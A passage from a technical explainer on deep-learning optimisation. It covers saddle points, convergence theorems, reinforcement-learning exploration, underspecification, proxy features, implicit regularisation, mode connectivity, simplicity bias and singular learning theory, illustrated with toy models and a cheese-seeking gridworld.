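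Depth makes some saddles harder to leave. Kawaguchi showed that with one hidden layer, every saddle has a direction of downward curvature, but that deeper networks have saddles without one. For example, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(abc-1)^2$ has a saddle at the origin where all second derivatives are zero, and along $a=b=c=s$ the loss falls only as $s^3$. If time is measured as the number of steps multiplied by a very small step size, training from $a=b=c=0.01$ takes about 100 units to bring the product halfway to its target. With two factors instead of three, it takes 4.6. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, random starts almost never end at these flatter saddles, though its wider application to linear networks rests partly on a conjecture.

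Linear networks can compute only linear functions, however many layers they have. Kawaguchi extended the theorem to networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, by assuming that whether a unit is active does not depend on the input, which he acknowledged is unrealistic. A single ReLU unit with weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\max(0,w)-1)^2$ shows how the conclusion can fail. For every negative $w$, the output is 0, the loss is ½ and the slope is zero, so if the starting weight is drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero, gradient descent leaves it unchanged half the time.

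Adding units makes this failure rare. If ten such units feed the output, training on that one example stalls only if all ten start negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved a much more general result for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. Let $u$ be the list of predictions on the $n$ training examples and $y$ the list of correct answers. As the weights follow the gradient, the predictions obey

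$$\frac{du}{dt} = H(t)\,(y-u),$$

where each entry of the matrix $H$ measures how much a weight change that helps one example also moves the prediction on another. If the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays above some positive number, the error shrinks exponentially to zero. In a very wide network each weight needs to move only slightly, so $H$ hardly changes from its initial value, and that value is suitable if no two inputs are parallel.

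These theorems require enormous widths. The first result needs on the order of $n^6$ hidden units, or $10^{18}$ for 1,000 examples, before counting factors that depend on the data. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers deep networks with smooth activations. It lowers the required width to about $n^4H^2$ for networks whose layers have shortcut connections, where $H$ is now the number of layers. That is still $10^{14}$ units per layer for 1,000 examples and ten layers. Both proofs also assume squared error and full gradients instead of random batches, and both rely on the weights staying close to their starting values. In practical networks, the weights often move far enough to learn new features.

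Measurements on practical networks are therefore more informative about how much non-convexity matters. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found that the loss on straight lines between pairs of updates was convex with a probability close to 1 throughout training. Yunis also found the local non-convexity that Lipton had reported even in partly trained networks, but it was so slight that it appeared unimportant.

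### Targets with almost no gradient signal

Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that SGD can fail completely on a landscape where bad minima are not the problem. In their problems, the right output depends on only a few directions in a $d$-dimensional input, and the network's first layer has to find them. With one hidden unit, each update adds a multiple of the current input to the weight vector. If those multiples carry almost no information about the target, the weight vector nearly follows a random walk. A random direction in $d$ dimensions typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any given direction, so the weight vector stays almost at right angles to the directions that determine the output.

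Their hardest target is $\sin(u \cdot x)$, where $u$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt{d}$ and the inputs are Gaussian. The wave oscillates so quickly that positive and negative contributions to the gradient cancel unless the weights nearly line up with $u$. If $\rho$ is the cosine between the two, the average gradient has a length of at most

$$(1+\sqrt{d})\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{d}{2}(1-\rho^2)\right).$$

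For $d = 100$ and $\rho = 0.1$ this is about $3.5 \times 10^{-21}$, while the gradients on single examples are of ordinary size. Barzilai and Shamir prove that for large enough $d$, the loss of a two-layer network almost certainly stays practically unchanged for $e^{d^{1/3}}$ steps. That is only about 22,000 steps for $d = 1{,}000$, but about $10^{20}$ for $d = 100{,}000$. This holds even if the network's units are sine waves, the same form as the target. Other algorithms can learn such functions efficiently.

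Most targets are much easier. For a product of $p$ smooth, bounded functions with mean zero, each depending on a different direction, SGD needs roughly $d^{p-1}$ examples when $p$ is at least 2. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $p = 4$, that is about a billion examples, although reusing batches or transforming the labels can reduce the number. The proofs cover SGD with one new example per step and a loss based on the correlation between output and target, so they do not give running times for ordinary training. They do suggest that when a designer adds losses together, the total can fall a long way because the easy terms fall, while a term with a very weak signal stays near its starting value.

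### Plateaus and narrow valleys

A stalled loss can also start falling again. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, study networks that learn to imitate a fixed linear map. Such a map splits into independent components, called modes, each with a strength $s$. For a network with two layers of weights, small steps and weights that suitably match the modes, the learned strength $w$ of each mode follows

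$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(s-w).$$

With $s = 1$, this is the toy model's equation for the product $ab$ when $a = b$. Growth is slow while $w$ is near zero, then fast, then slow again as $w$ approaches $s$.

Suppose a network has to learn two modes with strengths 1 and 0.2, and its learned strength for each starts at 0.0001. It learns half of the stronger mode by time 4.6 and half of the weaker one only by time 19. In between, the parameters pass close to a saddle and the loss is almost flat. At time 10 the loss has fallen by 96%, from 0.52 to 0.019, but the network has learned less than 3% of the weaker mode. Whether it matters if training stops there depends on how much the designer cares about the weaker mode, which need not match that mode's share of the loss.

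Corlouer and colleagues found that the noise in SGD changed how long these transitions took but not their order. In one experiment, SGD needed about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, compared with 30 for a continuous-time simulation of SGD, so the theory predicts the order better than the timing. The equations assume that the modes do not interfere, but the same pattern appeared in experiments where this was only roughly true.

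Progress can be slow even on a convex landscape. On the bowl $\tfrac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2)$, the gradient at $(0.1, 1)$ is $(10, 1)$, so 99% of its squared length is in the $x$ direction. A step of size 0.02 moves $x$ from 0.1 to −0.1, which leaves the $x$ part of the loss unchanged, and $y$ from 1 to 0.98. The loss falls only because $y$ shrinks, and a larger step would make the $x$ part rise. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses such bowls in many dimensions with random noise. It proves that if the curvatures differ enough, there is a range of step sizes for which moving only in the steep directions raises the loss and moving only in the shallow ones lowers it.

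### Actions that a policy never tries

Reinforcement learning adds another source of flatness, because the policy determines which actions receive feedback. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, and the policy takes the rewarded action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The average return is $p$, and its slope in $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. Raising $\theta$ always increases the return, so there is no bad local optimum. But if $p$ is one in a million, the slope is also about one in a million, and only about one in 10,000 batches of 100 episodes contains the rewarded action. The remaining batches have zero reward and, under REINFORCE, leave the policy unchanged. If $p$ is exactly zero, the policy never gets a gradient towards the rewarded action.

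Supervised learning avoids this difficulty on the same choice. With the loss $-\log p$, the slope has size $1-p$, which is largest when the network is most wrong. A label identifies the right action even when the network would not have chosen it, whereas a reward only scores the action the policy took.

The problem gets worse if the familiar action earns 0.5 instead of 0, because every batch without the better action then pushes $\theta$ slightly further down. The average update over all possible batches still points towards the better action, but training may never sample the batches that contain it. Training can then settle on the familiar action, which earns half the available reward.

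The starting situations also affect what a policy discovers. In the cheese gridworld, the mouse starts in a random cell, so even an untrained policy often begins close to the cheese. If the mouse always started in the corner opposite the cheese and had only the 20 moves needed to reach it, random moves would succeed about once in six million episodes. Language models can face a similar problem. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO samples 16 answers at a time, about 98% of the groups contain no correct answer, so the correctness reward gives no gradient from those groups.

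### Whether gradient descent aims for a zero gradient

One proposal in online discussions of AI alignment is that gradient descent is misaligned with the training loss. The update is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so descent can stop at a poor minimum, a saddle or even a maximum. On this view, descent really minimises the size of the gradient, and the loss falls only as a side effect. Optimisation theorists often use a similar criterion. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) explains that much of the theory is about finding points where the gradient is small, because finding a global minimum can be intractable.

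The toy model is a counterexample to the proposal. On the line $a = b = s$, the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$ has length $\sqrt{2}\,s(1-s^2)$ for $s$ between 0 and 1. In a run from $s = 0.01$, this length starts at 0.014, rises to 0.54 and reaches zero only at the minimum. A method that minimised the size of the gradient would have gone to the saddle at $s = 0$, which was much closer. Gradient descent stops when the gradient is zero, but until then each small step lowers the loss and often makes the gradient larger.

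Noise weakens the proposal further. If one example has loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$ and another has $\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2$, the full gradient is zero at $x = 0$, but the individual gradients are −1 and 1. SGD with one example per batch and a fixed step size leaves that point immediately. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that the weights of deep networks trained by SGD often oscillate indefinitely. Shrinking the step size can stop the oscillation, but it also shrinks the updates at points where the gradient is not zero.

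Real training runs are also finite and often end with a substantial gradient. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* measured the size of the gradient over the full training set. With good optimisers, it fell for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT. It hardly fell for GPT-2, and it rose for the larger ImageNet collection, though both runs were still making progress. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, saw the gradient more than double late in the training of a language model with 120 million parameters. He traced the rise to the interaction between a changing step size and weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero. His correction removed the rise and lowered the loss.

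Some networks trained with weight decay have no useful point where the gradient is zero. If rescaling a group of weights leaves the output unchanged, the loss on the data has no slope along the rescaling direction. Weight decay adds a slope in that direction unless those weights are all zero, so the total gradient cannot vanish at any other point. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) uses this argument to help explain how gradient descent can keep lowering the loss in the long run, with many small rises, without settling at a point.

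### Low loss and new inputs

Training often reaches a low loss, but that alone is weak evidence of how a network will behave outside its training data. Du, Poczós and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which networks reached zero training loss even after researchers replaced a dataset's true labels with random ones. The random labels contained no rule that could help the networks with a new example.

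A higher training loss can go with better predictions on new data. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study regression where the labels follow a linear rule plus noise. If the weights start small, the hidden units first align with a few shared directions, and even a very wide network then acts like a narrow one. With more than about $d^3 \log d$ examples in $d$ dimensions, training a network of any width ends in a local minimum that does not fit the noise. The training loss there is above its global minimum, but the network's predictions on new data are close to the best possible.

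This result applies to new examples of the same kind as the training data. Models that reach the lowest possible training loss can still behave differently from one another off-distribution. For example, better optimisation would not determine whether a gridworld mouse trained with $\alpha = 0$ seeks the cheese or the corner.

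## Solutions with equal training loss that behave differently on new inputs

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) define the term this way in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They argue that when a procedure is underspecified, incidental choices such as the random seed can determine how the model behaves off-distribution. Training in the gridworld with $\alpha = 0$ is underspecified because a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker both have zero regret.

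Some failures on new inputs have a cause other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that the rest of the image lacks. In that case, the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use them, and every good training run will produce a model that does. If the procedure is underspecified, a model that ignores the marks would score just as well, and training may or may not produce it.

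D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Infected people pass on a disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only this difference. Growth of 0.2 per day fits $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 1.2$ with $D = 1$ equally well. The first pair implies that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and the second implies about 1.5%. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of $D$.

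### A target and a proxy that always appear together

Suppose a model receives two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the designer wants the output to equal $x_1$. In training, $x_1$ is always 1 and the proxy $x_2$ is always 3. A linear model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so its loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + 3w_2 - 1)^2.$$

Every pair of weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$ has zero loss. The designer wants $(1, 0)$, but $(0, \tfrac{1}{3})$, which uses only the proxy, fits equally well. If the proxy later drops to 0 while $x_1$ stays at 1, the first model still outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

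The gradient is $(w_1 + 3w_2 - 1)$ times the vector $(1, 3)$, so every step is a multiple of $(1, 3)$, and weights that start at zero always have the form $(s, 3s)$. The loss reaches zero when $s + 9s = 1$, which gives weights of $(0.1, 0.3)$. The proxy then supplies $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$ of the output, and without it the output falls to 0.1.

Gradient descent produces a model that relies more on the proxy here only because the proxy's values are larger. A larger input gives its weight a larger gradient, and the model then multiplies that weight by the larger input. If the designer had recorded the proxy in units that made it always equal ⅓, the weights would have been $(0.9, 0.3)$ and the proxy would have supplied only 10% of the output.

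This loss is convex, so non-convexity is not necessary for the problem. It can make the problem worse, however. Let each weight be the square of a parameter, $w_i = u_i^2$, and let training follow the gradient in very small steps. The parameters then change at the rates $2ru_1$ and $6ru_2$, where $r = 1 - w_1 - 3w_2$ is the remaining error. The weights therefore follow

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 4r\,w_1, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 12r\,w_2.$$

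Each weight now grows in proportion to its current size, and the proxy's proportional growth is three times as fast. If $w_1$ has grown by a factor of $k$, then $w_2$ has grown by $k^3$. With both weights starting at 0.001, the loss reaches zero when

$$0.001k + 0.003k^3 = 1,$$

which gives $k \approx 6.92$. The final weights are about $(0.007, 0.331)$, and the proxy supplies 99% of the output.

### Initialisation, architecture, step size and batch noise

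The linear model's final weights depend on where training starts, because every step is a multiple of $(1, 3)$ and so leaves $3w_1 - w_2$ unchanged. Training from $(0.5, -1.5)$ ends at $(1, 0)$, which gives the proxy no weight. In the squared version, the size of the starting weights also matters. The proxy ends up contributing 86% of the output if both weights start at 0.1, and 99.99% if both start at one millionth.

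Squaring the parameters changes the architecture. The models with and without squaring can both represent the intended solution and the proxy solution, but when training starts from 0.001, they divide the output differently.

Step size has a subtler effect. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, compare a gradient step of size $h$ with a continuous path that follows the slope for the same length of time. The continuous path from $\theta$ ends at

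$$\theta - h\nabla E + \tfrac{h^2}{2}H\nabla E + \dots,$$

where $E$ is the loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. A gradient step goes to $\theta - h\nabla E$, without the $h^2$ term. Since $H\nabla E$ is the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\nabla E\rVert^2$, a continuous path matches the step more closely if it descends a modified loss:

$$\tilde E(\theta) = E(\theta) + \frac{h}{4}\lVert\nabla E(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

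The extra term is an *implicit regulariser*, a penalty that nobody wrote into the loss but that affects training approximately as if someone had. It favours paths with shallower slopes, and larger steps strengthen it.

In the linear two-feature model, the penalty depends only on the error $r$, so it does not affect which solution training reaches. In the squared version, it equals $hr^2(w_1 + 9w_2)$, which for a given error is smaller when the model uses the proxy less. Gradient descent with $h = 0.1$ from the same start of 0.001 ends near $(0.009, 0.330)$ instead of $(0.007, 0.331)$. The change is in the predicted direction, but the proxy still supplies 99% of the output.

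In Barrett and Dherin's experiments on image classifiers, a stronger penalty was associated with lower test error. As a control, they added the squared gradient to the loss explicitly, which also improved test accuracy. Their theory covers only full-batch gradient descent with moderate step sizes, although they saw the effect with SGD as well. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it leaves the global minima in place and does not help training escape a local minimum. Flatter solutions also need not behave differently on new inputs. For the network that multiplies its input by $a$ and $b$, larger steps lead to flatter minima, but all the minima compute the same function.

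The evidence on batch noise is mixed. Corlouer and colleagues cite a proof that noise biases training towards sparser solutions in diagonal linear networks, a class that includes the squared model. A sparse solution is not necessarily the one the designer wants, since both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, \tfrac{1}{3})$ use a single feature. They also cite experiments on image networks and transformers in which training that switched from high to low noise converged to the same solution as training with low noise throughout. Those experiments used new data at every step, so they may not apply to training that repeats a small dataset.

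Practical training combines many such influences, and theorists have mostly analysed them in simple models. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose measuring them instead. They look for a penalty whose gradient explains why the weights did not follow the loss alone. Their method recovered penalties they had added deliberately and the penalty on squared weights that theory predicts for early stopping. It can test only the kinds of penalty that researchers propose, and a good fit does not prove that training with the penalty would reproduce the original network.

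### Runs that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by repeating the same training with different random seeds. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, from one pretrained model, varying the seed and the distribution of the initial weights. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

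| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Runs of the same model were almost equally accurate on ordinary images but varied much more on some of the altered ones. A run's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on altered images. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its runs varied more on images with altered contrast.

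The same team found such differences in medical systems. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Two copies that were similarly well calibrated on the familiar cameras gave clearly different probabilities on the new one.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average.

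McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the models had learned to use syntax or just relied on shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though the two sentences contain the same words. On sentence pairs like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. A developer who trained only one model would not know how much its score depended on chance.

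D'Amour and colleagues also varied the seed used to pretrain BERT. They pretrained five copies, fine-tuned each 20 times, and measured how strongly each model's associations between gender and occupation correlated with American employment statistics. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, this correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, while the models' scores on the task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. Both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seeds contributed to the differences.

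The choice of test examples can explain small differences between runs, but it cannot plausibly explain a range as wide as 0% to 66%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between runs.

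These models are small by current standards (the larger BERT has 340 million parameters). The results show that seeds can change behaviour a great deal, but do not establish how much they matter in today's largest language models. Yunis provides newer but indirect evidence from language modelling. He tried several ways of making ensemble members learn different features, and none of the resulting ensembles predicted out-of-distribution text better than a random ensemble. Random variation may already have supplied the useful diversity, or the methods may have failed to add any.

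### Loss barriers between solutions

Two minima are *mode connected* if some path joins them without crossing a barrier of higher loss, and *linearly connected* if the straight line between them crosses no such barrier. In the squared two-feature model, the intended solution at $(1, 0)$ and the proxy solution at about $(0, 0.58)$ are mode connected but not linearly connected. Both lie on the ellipse $u_1^2 + 3u_2^2 = 1$, where the loss is zero everywhere. Halfway along the straight line between them, the model outputs 0.5 and the loss is 0.125.

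Juneja, Bansal and colleagues looked for such barriers between McCoy and colleagues' BERT models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). They compared the five models that relied least on shared words with the five that relied on them most. Loss stayed low along straight lines between models in the same group, but lines between the groups usually crossed a barrier. This happened even though the loss was measured on ordinary sentences that did not test whether a model relied on shared words.

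Juneja and colleagues grouped all the models into basins, meaning regions where the straight line between two models meets almost no barrier. A model's basin predicted which rule it followed much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. On a second task, detecting duplicate questions, models near the edge of the word-matching basin sometimes moved towards the other basin during training. Models near its centre became more firmly part of it, so more training would not have corrected them.

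Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the groups also differed somewhat in accuracy on the training distribution, so the solutions were not exactly equal even there.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to photographs and let its position indicate the correct label. Networks trained with the box relied on different features from networks trained without it. Loss stayed low along simple curved paths between the two kinds of network, but not along straight paths.

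Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordered hidden units. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and support it with experiments in other settings. The allowance for symmetries is needed because, in the squared model, the settings $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ compute the same function, but the loss halfway between them is ½. Networks that use different mechanisms can still be joined by a straight low-loss path. In the linear two-feature model, a straight line of zero loss joins the intended solution to the proxy solution.

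Their results also suggest that a little clean data may not remove a learned proxy. They trained networks on photographs, 60% of which contained the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 photographs without it. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate with a method that pushes the parameters across a loss barrier and makes the network represent images with and without the box similarly.

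| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Barrier method |
|---|---|---|
| No box: correct answers | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position: correct answers | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Photograph replaced, box kept: answers that follow the box | 83.4% | 8.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on the usual test with clean photographs, although that network still followed the box whenever one appeared. A large learning rate could remove the reliance on the box, but Lubana and colleagues warn that it probably also damages useful features learned in the first round of training. Their own method was less successful on a harder dataset with 100 classes. When 90% of its original training images contained the cue, the network still followed the cue in 46% of tests with a replaced photograph.

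### Simplicity bias

Training can consistently favor one solution over others that fit the data equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments on datasets with several features that each predicted the label perfectly. In one dataset, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object, and either half was enough to classify the image. The experimenters scrambled either the simplest feature or all the others, then measured how well the trained network could still separate two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the score to about 0.5, while scrambling all the others left it at 1.00.

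The networks had therefore ignored every feature but the simplest. This *simplicity bias* appeared in several kinds of network and with different optimisers, activation functions and forms of regularisation. It helps the designer if the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the training data, and hurts if a proxy is simpler.

The BERT runs may have varied so much because neither rule had a decisive advantage. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that fits this explanation. Researchers trained each of six kinds of network 100 times on data consistent with two different rules. Some kinds learned the same rule in every run, while others learned one rule in some runs and the other rule in the rest.

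Researchers also have to decide what counts as simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations were confined to partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. They define the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. In the two-feature example, neither feature is simpler in any obvious sense, and gradient descent favours the one with the larger values.

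### Gradient descent or the volume of solutions

Researchers disagree about whether gradient descent itself selects solutions that generalise well, or whether such solutions fill most of the low-loss region. The second view, called the *volume hypothesis*, predicts that guess and check would generalise about as well as SGD. Guess and check is a very inefficient method that draws random weights until they fit the training data.

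An early test supported the volume view. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared the probability that SGD ends at a given function with the probability of reaching it by random sampling, given that both fit the data. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, and the paper concluded that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias. Chiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 using guess and check on small networks.

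Peleg and Hein disputed Chiang and colleagues' results in 2024. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that they attributed those results to the choice of initialisation and the scaling of the loss. In Peleg and Hein's own experiments, guess and check generalised worse than SGD.

The two-feature example shows why initialisation matters. Suppose an experimenter draws the linear model's weights from a standard normal distribution. Guess and check then gives solutions in which the proxy supplies 90% of the output on average, with a standard deviation of 95 percentage points. Gradient descent started from random draws from that distribution gives the same spread of solutions, because it corrects the error along $(1, 3)$ and leaves the rest of the draw unchanged. If gradient descent always starts at zero, the proxy supplies 90% every time.

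In the squared version, guess and check with standard normal parameters gives the proxy an average of 54% of the output, compared with 99% for gradient flow from starting weights of 0.001. This difference need not come from gradient descent. If the random parameters have a standard deviation of 0.03, similar to the size of that small start, the guesses that fit also give the proxy more than 99%, although random guessing would practically never find one. A claim about the volume of a set of solutions therefore has a definite meaning only for a specified parameter distribution.

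Theoretical results also differ between networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that multiplies several matrices together to recover a matrix from partial measurements, when the rows and columns of the matrix being recovered follow a few shared patterns. The paper proves that, for certain activation functions, guess and check gets worse as the multiplied matrices become wider, until it does no better than random weights that ignore the data. With linear activations and suitable normalisation, guess and check gets better as the number of multiplied matrices grows, and eventually becomes perfect. Gradient descent generalised well in all of the paper's experiments.

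The experiments may disagree partly because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, because guess and check quickly becomes too slow with more. Yang and colleagues used a different sampling method with much larger datasets. They found that typical low-loss solutions often generalised as well as those from SGD, or better, although in one case the effect disappeared for wide networks.

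Pakman and colleagues examined the range in between, using image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each equal to 1 or −1. They trained these classifiers on 30, 300 or 600 examples. They could not count all the possible settings of the weights, so they estimated how many produce each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that becomes less likely to revisit combinations it has already seen often. They then compared the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training data with the test accuracy from gradient training.

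Across three architectures and two datasets, the advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the number of examples grew. The path of training therefore seems to matter less with more data, and the volume of solutions may then account for most of the result. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also reports that adding data changes which minima are large, and that some small minima generalise well. Neither finding establishes what happens in networks with billions of continuous weights.

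These comparisons mostly measure accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data, so they do not show which of two rules a system will follow off-distribution. The cheese gridworld with $\alpha = 0$ would allow a more direct test. Researchers could estimate how much of the zero-regret volume consists of corner-seekers and compare that with the share of corner-seekers among many trained mice, using the same distribution for random sampling and for initial weights. They could then repeat training with different optimisers, step sizes and batch sizes. If volume determines how often training produces each kind of mouse, the two shares should match and stay about the same across training methods. If the share among trained mice changed with the method, that would mean the path of training also affects which goal the mouse learns.

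## Why training can prefer a simpler policy that scores worse

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian learning, makes the argument about the volume of solutions precise and extends it to solutions that fit the data unequally well. Under its formula, a learner with limited data can favour a worse-scoring solution because more parameter settings come close to it.

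### Volume and the local learning coefficient

The one-parameter loss $L(w) = w^4(w-1)^2$ is zero at both $w = 0$ and $w = 1$, but it rises like $w^4$ near 0 and like $(w-1)^2$ near 1. The values of $w$ with a loss below 0.0001 fill an interval about 0.2 wide around 0 and about 0.02 wide around 1. If the tolerance shrinks to $10^{-8}$, the widths are about 0.02 and 0.0002, so the volume around 0 grows from 10 times the volume around 1 to 100 times.

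In general, the volume of settings around a minimum whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of it shrinks as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). It is ¼ at $w = 0$ and ½ at $w = 1$. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time the loss has to be twice as close to its minimum.

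If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, a minimum with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$. Neural networks usually have a much lower $\lambda$ because many changes to their parameters leave the function the same. The network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ has two parameters, but $\lambda = 1/2$ at $(1,1)$, because the loss rises across the valley and stays at zero along it. Models with such flat directions are called *singular*, which gives the theory its name. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that, in this theory, a simpler solution has a smaller $\lambda$ but not necessarily fewer parameters.

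### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior, and after $n$ examples it forms the *posterior* by multiplying the prior weight of each setting $w$ by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on those examples. If the loss is a negative log-probability, this factor is the probability that $w$ assigns to the data, and the procedure is Bayes' rule.

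The volume formula determines how much of the posterior lies near a given minimum $w_0$. The volume with a loss between $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon + d\varepsilon$ above the minimum is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}d\varepsilon$. If we ignore random variation in the data, the total weight of the region is proportional to

$$e^{-nL_n(w_0)}\int_0^\infty \varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon \;\propto\; e^{-nL_n(w_0)}\,n^{-\lambda}.$$

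The negative logarithm of this weight is the region's *free energy*:

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n.$$

A region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior. The first term in the free energy penalises a poor fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data, $n$. The second penalises complexity and grows only with $\log n$. The prior adds a roughly constant amount, which can matter when $n$ is small.

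Elliott and colleagues extend the formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with the regret $G$. They follow a convention from control theory and weight each policy $w$ by $e^{-nG_n(w)}$, because rewards are not probabilities. Here $G_n(w)$ estimates the policy's regret from $n$ recorded episodes. Other policies may have produced those episodes, so the estimate gives more weight to episodes that $w$ would have been more likely to produce.

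### The sample size at which the preference switches

Suppose policy 1 is simpler and policy 2 has lower regret. The difference between their free energies is

$$F_1 - F_2 \approx n(G_1 - G_2) - (\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\log n.$$

With little data the second term can dominate, and the posterior then favours the simpler policy. With enough data the first term always wins. The preference switches at the sample size $n^*$ where the two are equal:

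$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}{G_1 - G_2}.$$

Suppose the difference in $\lambda$ is 202, close to a difference that Elliott and colleagues estimated between two gridworld policies. If the simpler policy has 0.05 more regret, the ratio is about 4,000 and $n^*$ is about 43,000 episodes. If it has 0.005 more regret, $n^*$ is about 534,000 episodes. Making the difference in regret ten times smaller therefore makes $n^*$ about 12 times larger.

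In the cheese gridworld, such small differences might arise because few episodes put the cheese in a random cell. A mouse that always goes to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way, does as well as one that always seeks the cheese when the cheese is in that corner. When the cheese is in a random cell, its return is 0.62 lower on average, with a discount factor of 0.98. The cheese is in a random cell in a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, so the regret gap is $0.62\alpha$. Gaps of 0.05 and 0.005 correspond to $\alpha$ of about 0.08 and 0.008.

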